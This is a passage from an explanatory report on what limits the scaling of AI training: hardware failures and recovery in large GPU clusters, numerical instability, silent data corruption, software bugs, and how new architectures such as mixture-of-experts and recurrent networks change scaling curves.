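The last step lets the replica catch up without making the others wait. Suppose a parameter is 5.0 when the returning replica copies it, and the healthy replicas' gradients would change it by −0.1. The returning replica adds a gradient of zero to the sum, but it receives the same sum as the others and makes the same change, so every replica now has 4.9. The copying has to finish within one 20-second step, so each chip fetches its part directly from a matching chip in a healthy replica instead of from central storage.

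Meta had to write its own software for the exchange because NCCL cannot add or remove participants during a run. The new software chooses participants using the servers' CPUs and uses the GPUs only to move and add up the data. In tests with up to 16 participants, it was about as fast as NCCL.

Even agreeing on which replicas were healthy became a problem at this size. Meta simulated a 100,000-chip cluster on ordinary processors and found that an early version took 9 seconds to reach agreement. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available.

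Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but each one must hold the whole model in its chips' memory, so Meta keeps the number small. With 12 replicas, the cluster loses about 8% of its capacity while one is being repaired.

### One test on 98,000 chips

Meta tested the design once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each, in four buildings, training a model with several trillion parameters. When the engineers deliberately stopped one replica, the other 11 paused for about three minutes and then resumed at their normal speed per chip. When the repaired replica rejoined, its slow first step and the wait for it to finish loading delayed the whole cluster by about 100 more seconds.

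The measured total was therefore about 4 minutes 40 seconds, but Salpekar and colleagues report a stall of about three minutes. They identified two avoidable delays of 45 seconds each, one from a system that prevents sudden changes in electricity use when all the chips stop together and the other from a software bug. Removing both would bring the total close to three minutes, but Meta had not yet repeated the test with the fixes.

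With a three-minute stall, an 18-minute cycle has 7 minutes of training with 11 replicas and 8 minutes with all 12. Effective training time is then

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The formula printed in the paper has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%, but the reported 80% is correct under the stated assumptions. With the stall that Meta measured, the result would be about 72%. All of these figures depend on the paper's unexplained assumption that failures come every 18 minutes. If they came every 50 minutes, the design would be effective about 93% of the time.

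### Whether missing replicas harm the model

When a replica drops out, the next steps use a smaller batch. To test whether this harms the model, Meta used 256 H100s to train mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens each. The engineers began stopping replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the most severe test, three replicas were missing for two periods of 4,000 steps in every 11,000 steps.

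Over the whole run, Salpekar and colleagues saw no clear difference in loss from uninterrupted training, though the loss fluctuated more over short stretches, especially with three replicas missing. The models also did about as well as those trained without interruption on separate sets of code, mathematics, reasoning and general text. Multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, by the square root of the share of healthy replicas smoothed out some of the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, this lowers the rate by about 4%.

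This is reasonable evidence that an occasional missing replica does little harm, since the loss is not very sensitive to small changes in batch size. But each of these runs used only about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that applying the conclusion to a model with trillions of parameters is an extrapolation.

### How useful capacity changes with the number of chips

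A simplified calculation shows how failures could limit the size of a cluster. It is an illustration and does not describe any real cluster. Suppose that failures are proportional to the number of chips N, with one every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, and that each failure stops the cluster for 10 minutes. There are then N/1,800,000 failures per minute, and the cluster loses N/180,000 of its time. Its useful capacity, measured as the number of chips that could do the same work without ever stopping, is

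N × (1 − N/180,000) = N − N²/180,000

Capacity peaks at 90,000 chips, which do the work of 45,000 running without interruption. Beyond that, each added chip causes more lost work than it contributes. If each failure stalls the cluster for only three minutes, the peak moves to 300,000 chips, which do the work of 150,000.

The formula assumes that failures keep arriving at the same rate while the cluster is stopped. If they occur only while training runs, as in the earlier example of a cluster with half-hour restarts, the cluster trains for 1,800,000/N minutes, stops for 10, and starts again. Its capacity is then

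N / (1 + N/180,000)

This curve levels off at the work of 180,000 chips and never falls.

| Chips | 10-minute stop, failures at any time | 10-minute stop, failures only while training | 3-minute stop, failures at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36,000 | 39,000 | 46,000 |
| 90,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 | 77,000 |
| 100,000 | 44,000 | 64,000 | 83,000 |
| 180,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 113,000 | 150,000 |

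Real failures sometimes interrupt a recovery. *SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025), a report on training with newly introduced accelerator chips, describes many jobs that failed within 5 to 20 minutes of starting, often while still loading data or a checkpoint. But real failures come at irregular times, so the fall to zero in the first column is too severe. If failures occur at random and each one restarts the 10-minute recovery, the cluster trains only when the last 10 minutes have been free of failures, which has probability e^(−N/180,000). Capacity then peaks at 180,000 chips doing the work of 66,000, and declines slowly as the cluster grows further.

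The result is just as sensitive to the failure rate. With a 10-minute stop and the failure rate Meta measured at 32,000 chips, the first formula peaks at about 250,000 chips doing the work of 125,000. However, recovery time is not really fixed, because reconnecting takes longer in larger clusters, and this lowers the peak. Counting the work a missing replica would have done also lowers the peak for Meta's fault-tolerant design, from 300,000 chips to about 250,000.

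The engineering limit therefore has its own curve, but the curve applies only to a single run. By the first formula, a company with 180,000 chips could run two separate jobs of 90,000 and get the work of 45,000 chips from each.

### Failure rates and recovery in other clusters

Other developers report very different failure rates. The table below converts their figures to interruptions per 1,000 chips per day. The comparison is rough because Lablup counts every run that ended abnormally, Microsoft counts disruptions anywhere in its cluster, and the ByteDance rows cover incidents resolved by the company's recovery system, excluding deliberate code changes.

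| Cluster | Chips | Time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, ordinary model | 9,600 | 14 hours | 0.2 |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.3 |
| ByteDance, MoE model | 9,600 | 8 hours | 0.3 |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 0.5 |
| Meta, figure for 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 hours | 0.9 |
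| Microsoft, first months | Over 1,600 | 4.3 hours | About 3 |

ByteDance reached an effective training time of up to 97% during a three-month run on 9,600 chips. When its engineers can't quickly tell which server is at fault, they remove the whole suspect group of about eight, even though usually only one or two are faulty. Removing a few healthy servers for testing wastes much less computing time than leaving 9,600 chips idle. Wan and colleagues also found that restarting the job without replacing anything resolved 23% of failures in 19 of their largest jobs.

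The same cluster had more trouble with an MoE model than with an ordinary one, as the table shows. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the many custom optimizations that MoE training needs, which introduce new bugs. They also treat code changes as a routine reason to stop training, but they hold changes that aren't urgent until the next failure, so that one restart serves both purposes. On 16,384 chips, restarting the software without reassigning the servers took 65 seconds, while returning the whole job to the queue took 768 seconds.

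When Microsoft first used its new accelerators, half of the jobs on more than 1,440 chips failed within 2.67 hours, and recovery took 2.5 hours on average. A large job could therefore spend about as long recovering as training. Between March and July 2025, Microsoft cut the average recovery to under 10 minutes and extended the longest uninterrupted large job from 24 to 80 hours. It tested each server before assigning it to a job and automated the response to failures. By July, 98% of recoveries from hardware failures needed no human help. These gains came from operating the cluster better, while it grew only modestly, from 1,688 to 2,144 chips.

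On Lablup's much smaller cluster, ordinary problems hindered recovery. The job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, so a restart could fail for lack of spares. Automatic restarts once failed for hours because engineers had replaced some hardware and nobody had renewed its software licences. With 60 servers, a storage problem made start-up take more than eight hours, though it had not appeared in tests with two to four. Median downtime was 1.9 hours for successful automatic restarts and 3.3 hours for manual ones, but only four recoveries were automatic.

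### Components that slow down without failing

A component that slows down can be harder to deal with than one that breaks, because it may not trigger an alarm. If one chip in 10,000 computes at half speed, the other 9,999 wait for it at every step, and the whole job runs at little more than half speed.

Slowdowns are common in large clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* cites one study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which slow components affected 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by an average of 35%. In another study, stragglers (chips or servers that finish late) wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours, mainly because of uneven division of the work rather than faulty hardware. Ferrero and colleagues cite an average duration of 72 minutes for network slowdowns caused by congestion, long enough to affect more than 200 steps of 20 seconds each.

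Engineers can find a slow chip by comparing it with the others. At Meta, they look for the chip that spends the least time exchanging gradients, because it starts the exchange last and doesn't wait for the others. ByteDance checks every 10 seconds what the software on each server is doing and, after five rounds, removes the group that most often differs from the rest. Lablup's operators had no measurements of each training step, so they noticed slow servers only when whole runs differed in speed. Three of their 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs.

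Healthy chips can also delay one another through short, random pauses. Microsoft traced some of these to Python's garbage collection, which briefly stops a program to free unused memory. If each of 2,048 chips paused at random in one step out of every 1,000, at least one chip would pause in 87% of steps, and all the others would wait. If all the chips paused in the same step instead, only one step in 1,000 would be slow. Microsoft therefore turned off automatic garbage collection and ran it on every chip at fixed intervals. Old data that earlier jobs left in the servers' memory also caused delays, so engineers now clear it before each run.

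A cluster can also reroute traffic around a slow link while training continues. Software from Ferrero and colleagues measures the speed of each path from the training traffic itself and switches to a new communication schedule when a slowdown persists. In simulations of large clusters with degraded links, it made training up to five times as fast as with a fixed schedule. The hardware prototype had only eight chips, so the benefit in a large working cluster is still unproven.

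### Failures while a model is serving users

Failures matter less for the total capacity of a service that answers users' questions, because a company can run many copies of the model that do not have to wait for each other. However, a single failed chip can stop the whole copy that runs on it. This is a particular problem for MoE models, whose experts may be spread over hundreds of chips.

Restarting a copy of DeepSeek V3 on 80 Huawei chips takes 83 seconds. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to about 10 seconds by keeping the healthy chips running. The system moves users' requests and the text generated so far from the failed chip to others, then reconnects the remaining chips. It needs no new checkpoints, because a model's parameters don't change while it answers questions.

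If the failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the system can load them onto another chip, which takes longer, or continue without them and send their tokens to the next most suitable experts. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 lost little accuracy when one thirty-second of its experts were missing.

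## Instability, corrupted numbers and bugs that do not stop a run

When a chip breaks during synchronous training, the run stops and engineers look for the cause. Other faults damage the model without stopping training. The loss may jump and then recover, or it may settle slightly too high, in which case engineers may never notice the fault.

### Attention scores that grow too large

A sudden jump in the loss is called a loss spike. Sometimes the loss soon returns to its old path, and sometimes training never recovers. One common cause lies in the attention step. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It compares the query of one token with the key of an earlier one by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results:

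score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. Softmax then divides the token's attention among the earlier tokens in proportion to e^score. A layer has many heads, which do this in parallel with separate queries and keys.

Attention takes the exponential of each score, so large scores can make training unstable. If two scores differ by 1, one token gets 2.7 times as much attention as the other. If training makes all the scores 20 times as large, the ratio becomes almost 500 million to one. Nearly all the attention then goes to a single token, and a small change in the parameters can switch it to a different one. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can grow steadily, often almost linearly, until the gradients spike.

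Moonshot AI ran into this problem while developing Kimi K2. It wanted to use Muon, an optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole, because a model learns more from each token with Muon than with AdamW. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter MoE model, the largest score quickly passed 1,000. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), scores that high usually make training unstable, and the problem is less common with AdamW.

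Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each head after every update. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query and key matrices each by √(100/S) and leaves other heads unchanged. If S is 400, for example, both matrices are halved, so the same tokens would now score 100. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary, notes that 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps and none needed it afterwards. Moonshot trained the full model without a loss spike. It did not train a full-size model without clipping for comparison, but the smaller trial makes it likely that clipping helped.

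*DeepSeek-V4* instead prevents large scores by applying RMSNorm to the queries and keys before comparing them. RMSNorm divides a list by the root mean square of its numbers. The score then cannot exceed the square root of the list's length, which is about 23 for the model's lists of 512 numbers, unless learned scaling factors enlarge it. Moonshot could not normalize the keys because Kimi K2's attention design avoids computing them in full when the model generates text.

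However, a high score is not always a fault. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working model from Alibaba. At least 26 of its heads exceeded Moonshot's limit of 100. During further training, the largest score stayed within 1% of its original value and clipping was unnecessary. Engineers therefore need to watch both the size of the scores and whether they are growing.

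### Spikes in mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek's engineers still had loss spikes while training V4. They linked the spikes to outliers, or unusually large values, in the MoE layers. Routing, the step that chooses experts for each token, seemed to make the outliers worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily.

DeepSeek's engineers found two remedies. The first limits the values inside each expert, which multiplies two sets of numbers together. They kept one set between −10 and 10 and the other at or below 10.

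The second remedy, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts using slightly older parameters than the ones that process the tokens, so an update that creates outliers cannot change the routing at the same moment. Training takes about 20% longer while this is on, so the software uses it only for a while after a spike. If it were on for 2% of a run, it would add 0.4% to the training time. DeepSeek saw no loss of quality from either remedy, but it cannot fully explain why they work.

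A 2023 study, described in *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), instead linked loss spikes in 1.7-billion-parameter models to gradient spikes in particular parameters. Its remedy was to change the starting values of the embedding parameters, whereas *Knocking-Heads Attention* reduces spikes by making the attention heads share some of their matrices.

*EnergyCal* (2026), which tests a new remedy for loss spikes in MoE models, detects spikes automatically by comparing each loss with the median of the previous 101 losses, allowing for their usual scatter. If the loss jumps and stays high, the median soon rises to match it and the detector stops reporting a problem. The study therefore also records the highest loss and the final loss on text outside the training set.

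### Why small tests miss instability

Small tests can miss an instability partly because they are short. Suppose the largest attention score rises by 1 every 100 steps. A test of 5,000 steps would end with a harmless score of 50, but a run of 200,000 steps would reach 2,000.

Wider models are also more sensitive to the learning rate. Each number a layer outputs is a sum with one term for each input number. Before training, the terms are random and partly cancel out, but a training step changes the parameters in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. With an optimizer like AdamW, the effect of a step on the layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the width. A learning rate that works in a narrow model may therefore make a wide one unstable.

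A rule called maximal update parametrization (μP) corrects for this by reducing the learning rate for the inner matrices by the same factor as the width increases. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives about 0.00016 at a width of 16,384. This allows hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers search for good settings on small models, where each trial takes little compute, and then carry them over to a large one.

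Muon needs a smaller learning-rate correction. With updates scaled as in DeepSeek-V4, the effect of a step grows with the square root of the width. The smaller V4 model has a width of 4,096 and the larger one 7,168, so the larger model's learning rate should be about 76% of the smaller one's. DeepSeek used 0.00020 for the larger model and 0.00027 for the smaller, a ratio of 74%. DeepSeek does not explain these values in its report, but they fit the rule well.

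Transfer across widths does not solve the problem of short tests, because a score can still grow slowly for months even when the developer has chosen the right learning rate.

### Chips that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes lasting faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weaknesses that appear early in use, and wear. Some faults appear only with certain voltages, temperatures or inputs, so a chip can pass a test and still produce wrong results during training.

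Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 chips had 37 interruptions from numerical problems, 5.5% of all its interruptions. At Meta's reported interruption rate, this is about one every two days. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven of the roughly 4,000 servers. Automatic tools handled many other failures well, but each of these investigations took engineers several hours to several days.

In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. A smaller error in the same parameters would have been much harder to notice.

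Tyagi and colleagues cite six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Google repeated computations that should give identical results and scanned idle machines for faults, according to its 2023 report on Gemini.

Repeating a computation is a useful test only if healthy chips always give the same answer, and normally they may not. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Chips often add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, so two correct runs can differ slightly.

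Meta's test removes these differences. It runs a short training job on a single server with the same data each time and turns off fast routines whose results can vary. Every healthy server should then produce exactly the same checkpoint, so any server that produces a different one is suspect. The test can still miss an intermittent fault. If a fault affects 1% of steps at random, a 100-step test has a 37% chance of missing it, and a 500-step test has a less than 1% chance.

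DeepSeek made its main training software deterministic as well. Its chips write partial results to separate areas of memory and then add them in a fixed order. Engineers can therefore replay part of a real run to look for the source of a spike. DeepSeek reports that making the software deterministic adds very little to the cost of training.

### Training with a deliberately faulty chip

To measure the damage such faults do, Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the design of NVIDIA's H100 chip and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then inserted patterns that the chip's own safeguards would miss into 7,664 complete training runs. Each run used 16 chips, one of which was treated as faulty.

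They trained two versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The table gives results for the smaller one in three number formats. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 covers a wider range with less precision. FP8 uses 8 bits. "Unchanged" means the final perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was within 1% of its value in a healthy run.

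| Number format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Most runs survived, but the number format affected how the others failed. Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because almost all of its surviving models were normal, even though FP8 runs crashed most often. A crash wastes a developer's time but reveals the fault, while more of the damage in FP16 runs goes unnoticed.

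Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer made no measurable difference to perplexity. When they occurred in 5% or more, some models got worse. With FP16 and a fault at every step, the typical model still had a normal perplexity of 28.6, but the worst 5% of runs had perplexities of at least 192. That is equivalent to a loss of about 5.3, compared with 3.4 for the typical model. Faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones.

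The damage also depended on where the error occurred. Errors in the parameter gradients did little damage because the chips average those gradients and the optimizer smooths them over many steps. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradients passed back to earlier layers, were much worse because later calculations depended on them.

Most training software skips an update if the loss is NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as dividing zero by zero. This check prevented many crashes, but it cannot catch a wrong value that is still a valid number. Some runs finished with a higher loss without producing a NaN. In others, the loss looked normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of the healthy model.

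Different parameters don't necessarily make a model worse, since many sets of parameters can work equally well. But the larger GPT-2 models also lost accuracy on two language tests, sometimes even when the loss had recovered or never looked wrong. This suggests that the loss alone is not enough to detect corruption, though such small models are a weak guide to systems with trillions of parameters. One bad chip in 16 is also a much larger share than one in 32,000, and averaging over more chips would dilute some of its errors, but a large cluster is likely to contain more bad chips.

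### GPT-4.5 and a bug in addition

Software can corrupt a run in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model at the time of its release. The web page *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained it on exactly the same software and hardware stack as GPT-4. For example, the team had to change how the system managed the state of the run.

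During the GPT-4.5 training run, the team found a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the bug was in a fallback, an alternative version of the function, and gave wrong results without an error message. It took a lot of debugging to find. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* adds that the bug appeared rarely but recurred throughout the run. Such a bug is easy to mistake for a hardware fault, because the same code gives the right answer almost every time. Neither summary reports how much the bug affected the finished model.

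OpenAI had prepared with several large test runs. Its researchers and systems engineers worked together from the beginning, and they chose the shape of the model partly to suit the machines. During training they tracked many statistics besides the loss. According to Weights & Biases, the improved system would let OpenAI retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people than it originally needed. Much of the human effort therefore goes into reaching a new scale for the first time.

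### When a fault looks like a ceiling

These problems matter for the S-curve debate because scaling works only if several conditions hold at once:

1. The training objective must keep rewarding a better model of the data.
2. The data must contain patterns that are hard but possible to learn, with more to find as models grow.
3. The model design must be able to represent those patterns and stay numerically stable.
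4. The optimizer and its settings must keep reducing the loss.
5. The hardware and software must carry out the training correctly at full size.

Researchers have solved much of the first four for ordinary language models, so the fifth is now often the largest challenge in practice. The loss spikes in DeepSeek-V4 show that the third and fourth can still fail in a new design. If any of the five fails, extra compute brings less improvement, and it may not be possible to tell which one failed from the loss curve alone.

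In the earlier worked example, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss from 2.025 to 1.973. If a hidden fault added 0.03 to the larger model's loss, the measured loss would be 2.003, and the gain would be 0.022 instead of 0.052. A run without the fault could have reached that loss with about two and a half times Chinchilla's compute. Someone who didn't know about the fault would probably conclude that scaling had begun to fail. Hidden faults are most likely in the largest runs, which use more chips and newer software, and those are also the runs where people look for a ceiling.

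Reinforcement learning has already provided an example, since correcting a mismatch in numerical precision raised the apparent ceiling of one early recipe.

Developers can look for a fault by predicting the loss from smaller runs and investigating any large gap between the predicted and actual loss. A gap might also mean that the prediction was wrong. To check, they can use the same cluster and software to train a smaller model whose expected loss they already know. If that model also does worse than expected, the system is probably at fault. Otherwise the cause is still unknown, because some bugs appear only at full size.

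A bug can also make a model look better than it is. In some MoE designs, each expert chooses its tokens from a whole passage, so a later token can affect how the model processes an earlier one and give it a hint about the text it is supposed to predict. A large model may learn to rely on this hint even if a small one can't use it. The large model's training loss is then very low, but it performs badly when it writes new text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

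A model can disappoint without having a hidden fault. The scaling law for loss accounts for GPT-4.5's modest gains without assuming a new ceiling or a serious bug, although the page that quotes Tootoonchian calls the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws.

### Whether AI can take over the work

If AI agents could write and check training software reliably, developers would need fewer engineers to reach each new scale. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at many more long research tasks than they did in early 2026, but its figures cover research in general and do not measure the engineering hours a training run now needs.

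Independent evidence suggests that agents are still inconsistent. *AutoLab* (2026) gave 11 leading models long research and engineering tasks and let each model try every task three times. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.52 across all attempts, but 0.67 when only its best attempt at each task counted. Its best and worst scores on the same task were typically 0.34 apart. More capable models tended to be more consistent. These models were from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

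Agents' inconsistency matters less when engineers can tell which attempt is best. If an agent writes a faster version of an existing routine, engineers can time the new version and compare its output with the original's. DeepSeek designs some of its software so that the two outputs can match exactly, which makes the comparison simple to automate. Agents should therefore be most useful for work that can be checked this way.

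A bug like the one in PyTorch's addition function is much harder to hand over to agents, because the faulty code passes most tests and engineers may need a large part of the cluster to reproduce the bug. Agents could read logs and suggest causes, but someone still has to confirm the explanation.

Faster coding may even increase the number of hidden bugs. If agents tripled the number of software changes and halved the chance of a hidden bug in each, the number of hidden bugs would still rise by half. The benefit therefore depends on whether testing improves as quickly as code production. A test on a few servers cannot rule out a bug that appears only on 100,000 chips.

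## Whether a change of architecture starts a new curve

Developers can also get around a limit by changing the model instead of the system that trains it. Each scaling law in the earlier sections describes one architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations inside a model. A different architecture could follow a different curve, as a new technology can when it replaces an old one.

A useful test of whether a model is still a transformer is how it stores earlier text. In a transformer, each token has direct access to every earlier token, so the memory grows with the text. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps this property and changes only the feed-forward step, so it is still a transformer. A recurrent network is not, because it compresses all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer. Developers can train the same architecture to predict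 words, images or something more abstract, so a new prediction target does not by itself make a new architecture.

### Three ways to improve a curve

A new architecture can improve the scaling law for loss in three ways, which correspond to three constants in this formula:

L = E + F + K/(gC)^κ

E is the irreducible loss, C is training compute and K sets the scale. F is the additional loss that the architecture makes unavoidable. For example, if a model can process only the last 2,000 tokens, no amount of compute will let it use a name that appeared 10,000 tokens ago.

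Increasing g keeps the same curve but reaches each loss with less compute. With g = 3, the model needs a third as much. Increasing κ makes the curve steeper, so the saving grows with compute. Reducing F lowers the floor on loss, which for a test score would mean a higher ceiling.

In the following invented example, the original architecture has g = 1, κ = 0.176, F = 0.05 and K = 0.10. Each of the other columns changes one constant. Each entry is the loss above E.

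| Compute | Original | Lower cost (g = 3) | Steeper (κ = 0.25) | Lower floor (F = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.039 |

A researcher who tested only the smallest models would see no benefit from a steeper curve and could hardly tell a lower compute requirement from a lower loss floor. Separating these three effects requires testing models of increasing size.

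A comparison of architectures has to use the same training text, because the text also affects the exponent. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on progressively simpler text and found that the exponent changed steadily. Liu thinks that better architectures could at best raise the exponent for compute from one sixth to one half. Ten times the compute would then remove 68% of the reducible loss instead of 32%, but the estimate depends on two improvements that are still hypothetical.

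### Recurrent networks

Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. During training, the signal that corrects an early mistake has to travel back through every token in between. If each step kept 95% of the signal, less than 1% would remain after 100 tokens. The steps also have to run in order, which leaves much of a modern chip idle, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

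Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well as the transformers, but did worse on later tokens. This is evidence that the LSTMs' performance levels off with the length of the passage rather than with training compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers with older versions of four components to compare how their loss falls with compute. After subtracting an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9, they found scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

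The move to transformers seems to have made the curve steeper, while later changes to the components mostly reduced the compute needed without changing the curve's steepness. The gains from separate changes also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute over the LSTM at small scale, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute used in 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had made training 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTMs, but researchers have put much less effort into finding good settings for large LSTMs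 than for transformers.

When a new architecture has a steeper scaling curve, the measured rate of progress depends on which older architecture it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training ever larger MoE models. The models' efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, which the study assumes need twice as much compute as MoE models at every scale.

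Recurrent networks have also improved. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At the same compute, xLSTM had the lower loss. An independent comparison would be valuable, because one of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. Average loss can also hide poor recall of details from long texts, the traditional weakness of recurrent networks, whose memory has a fixed size.

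### How mixture of experts saves computation

An MoE layer sends each token through only a few of its experts, in four steps:

1. A small network called the router gives each expert a score for the token.
2. The layer chooses the few experts with the highest scores.
3. The system sends the token's list of numbers to the chips that hold those experts.
4. The experts transform the list, and the layer adds up their results, usually giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

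The saving is in arithmetic only. The chips still have to store every expert, and the network has to carry the tokens to and from the right chips. Suppose a model has a width of 7,168, uses two bytes per number, and sends each token to eight experts on other chips. Every MoE layer then moves about 230 kilobytes per token in the forward pass.

Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure the saving (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). In their largest test, they trained an MoE model and a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on the same trillion tokens.

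| | MoE model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 × 10²² FLOP |

The MoE model ended with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on other tests. It used about a seventh of the compute but needed almost three times as much memory for its parameters.

MoE models also need more text, which brings the shortage of text closer. At a budget of 10²² FLOP, the formulas from Tian and colleagues put the optimal number of training tokens for an MoE model at about 1.8 times the number for a dense one.

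*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) made a stricter comparison, giving MoE and dense models the same total parameters, compute and amount of distinct text. Li and colleagues trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. The MoE models still performed better, and did best when about 20% of their parameters were active. Such a model uses about a fifth as much computation per token as a dense model of the same size, so with equal compute it can process about five times as many tokens. Li and colleagues provided the extra tokens by repeating the text.

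This rules out the explanation that MoE models do better only because they are larger. The best share depends on how much memory a developer has. Tian and colleagues found that compute savings kept growing as models used a smaller share of their experts, but they let the total number of parameters increase. Their result therefore suits developers with plenty of memory, while the 20% figure suits those with little.

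Researchers disagree about whether MoE also makes the curve steeper. Tian and colleagues report that MoE's advantage grows with compute, which implies a steeper curve. Their formula relating loss to compute has no term for the irreducible loss, so its extrapolations to much larger runs may be unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the advantage is a constant factor of two, taken from earlier studies. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of when extra experts mainly change the constants of the scaling law rather than its exponents.

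### The predicted wall for dense transformers

In January 2023, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023), an analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted a practical limit for dense transformers between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train, using 100,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for about three months. A model ten times larger would also need ten times as much text, so training it would require 100 times the compute. That would cost about $30 billion and take a million chips more than two years.

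The arithmetic was correct, but it applied to dense models on the hardware of the time, and Patel expected new techniques to get past the limit. MoE reduces the computation per token by using only some of the model's parameters for each one. Training a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost roughly $770 million at Patel's prices. An MoE model of the same total size with 49 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V4's larger model, would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $24 million.

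The two models would differ in quality, however. If the sevenfold advantage in Ant Group's test also held at this size, the MoE model would perform as well as a dense model with about 340 billion parameters. Counting total parameters therefore greatly exaggerates how far developers have gone past the predicted wall.

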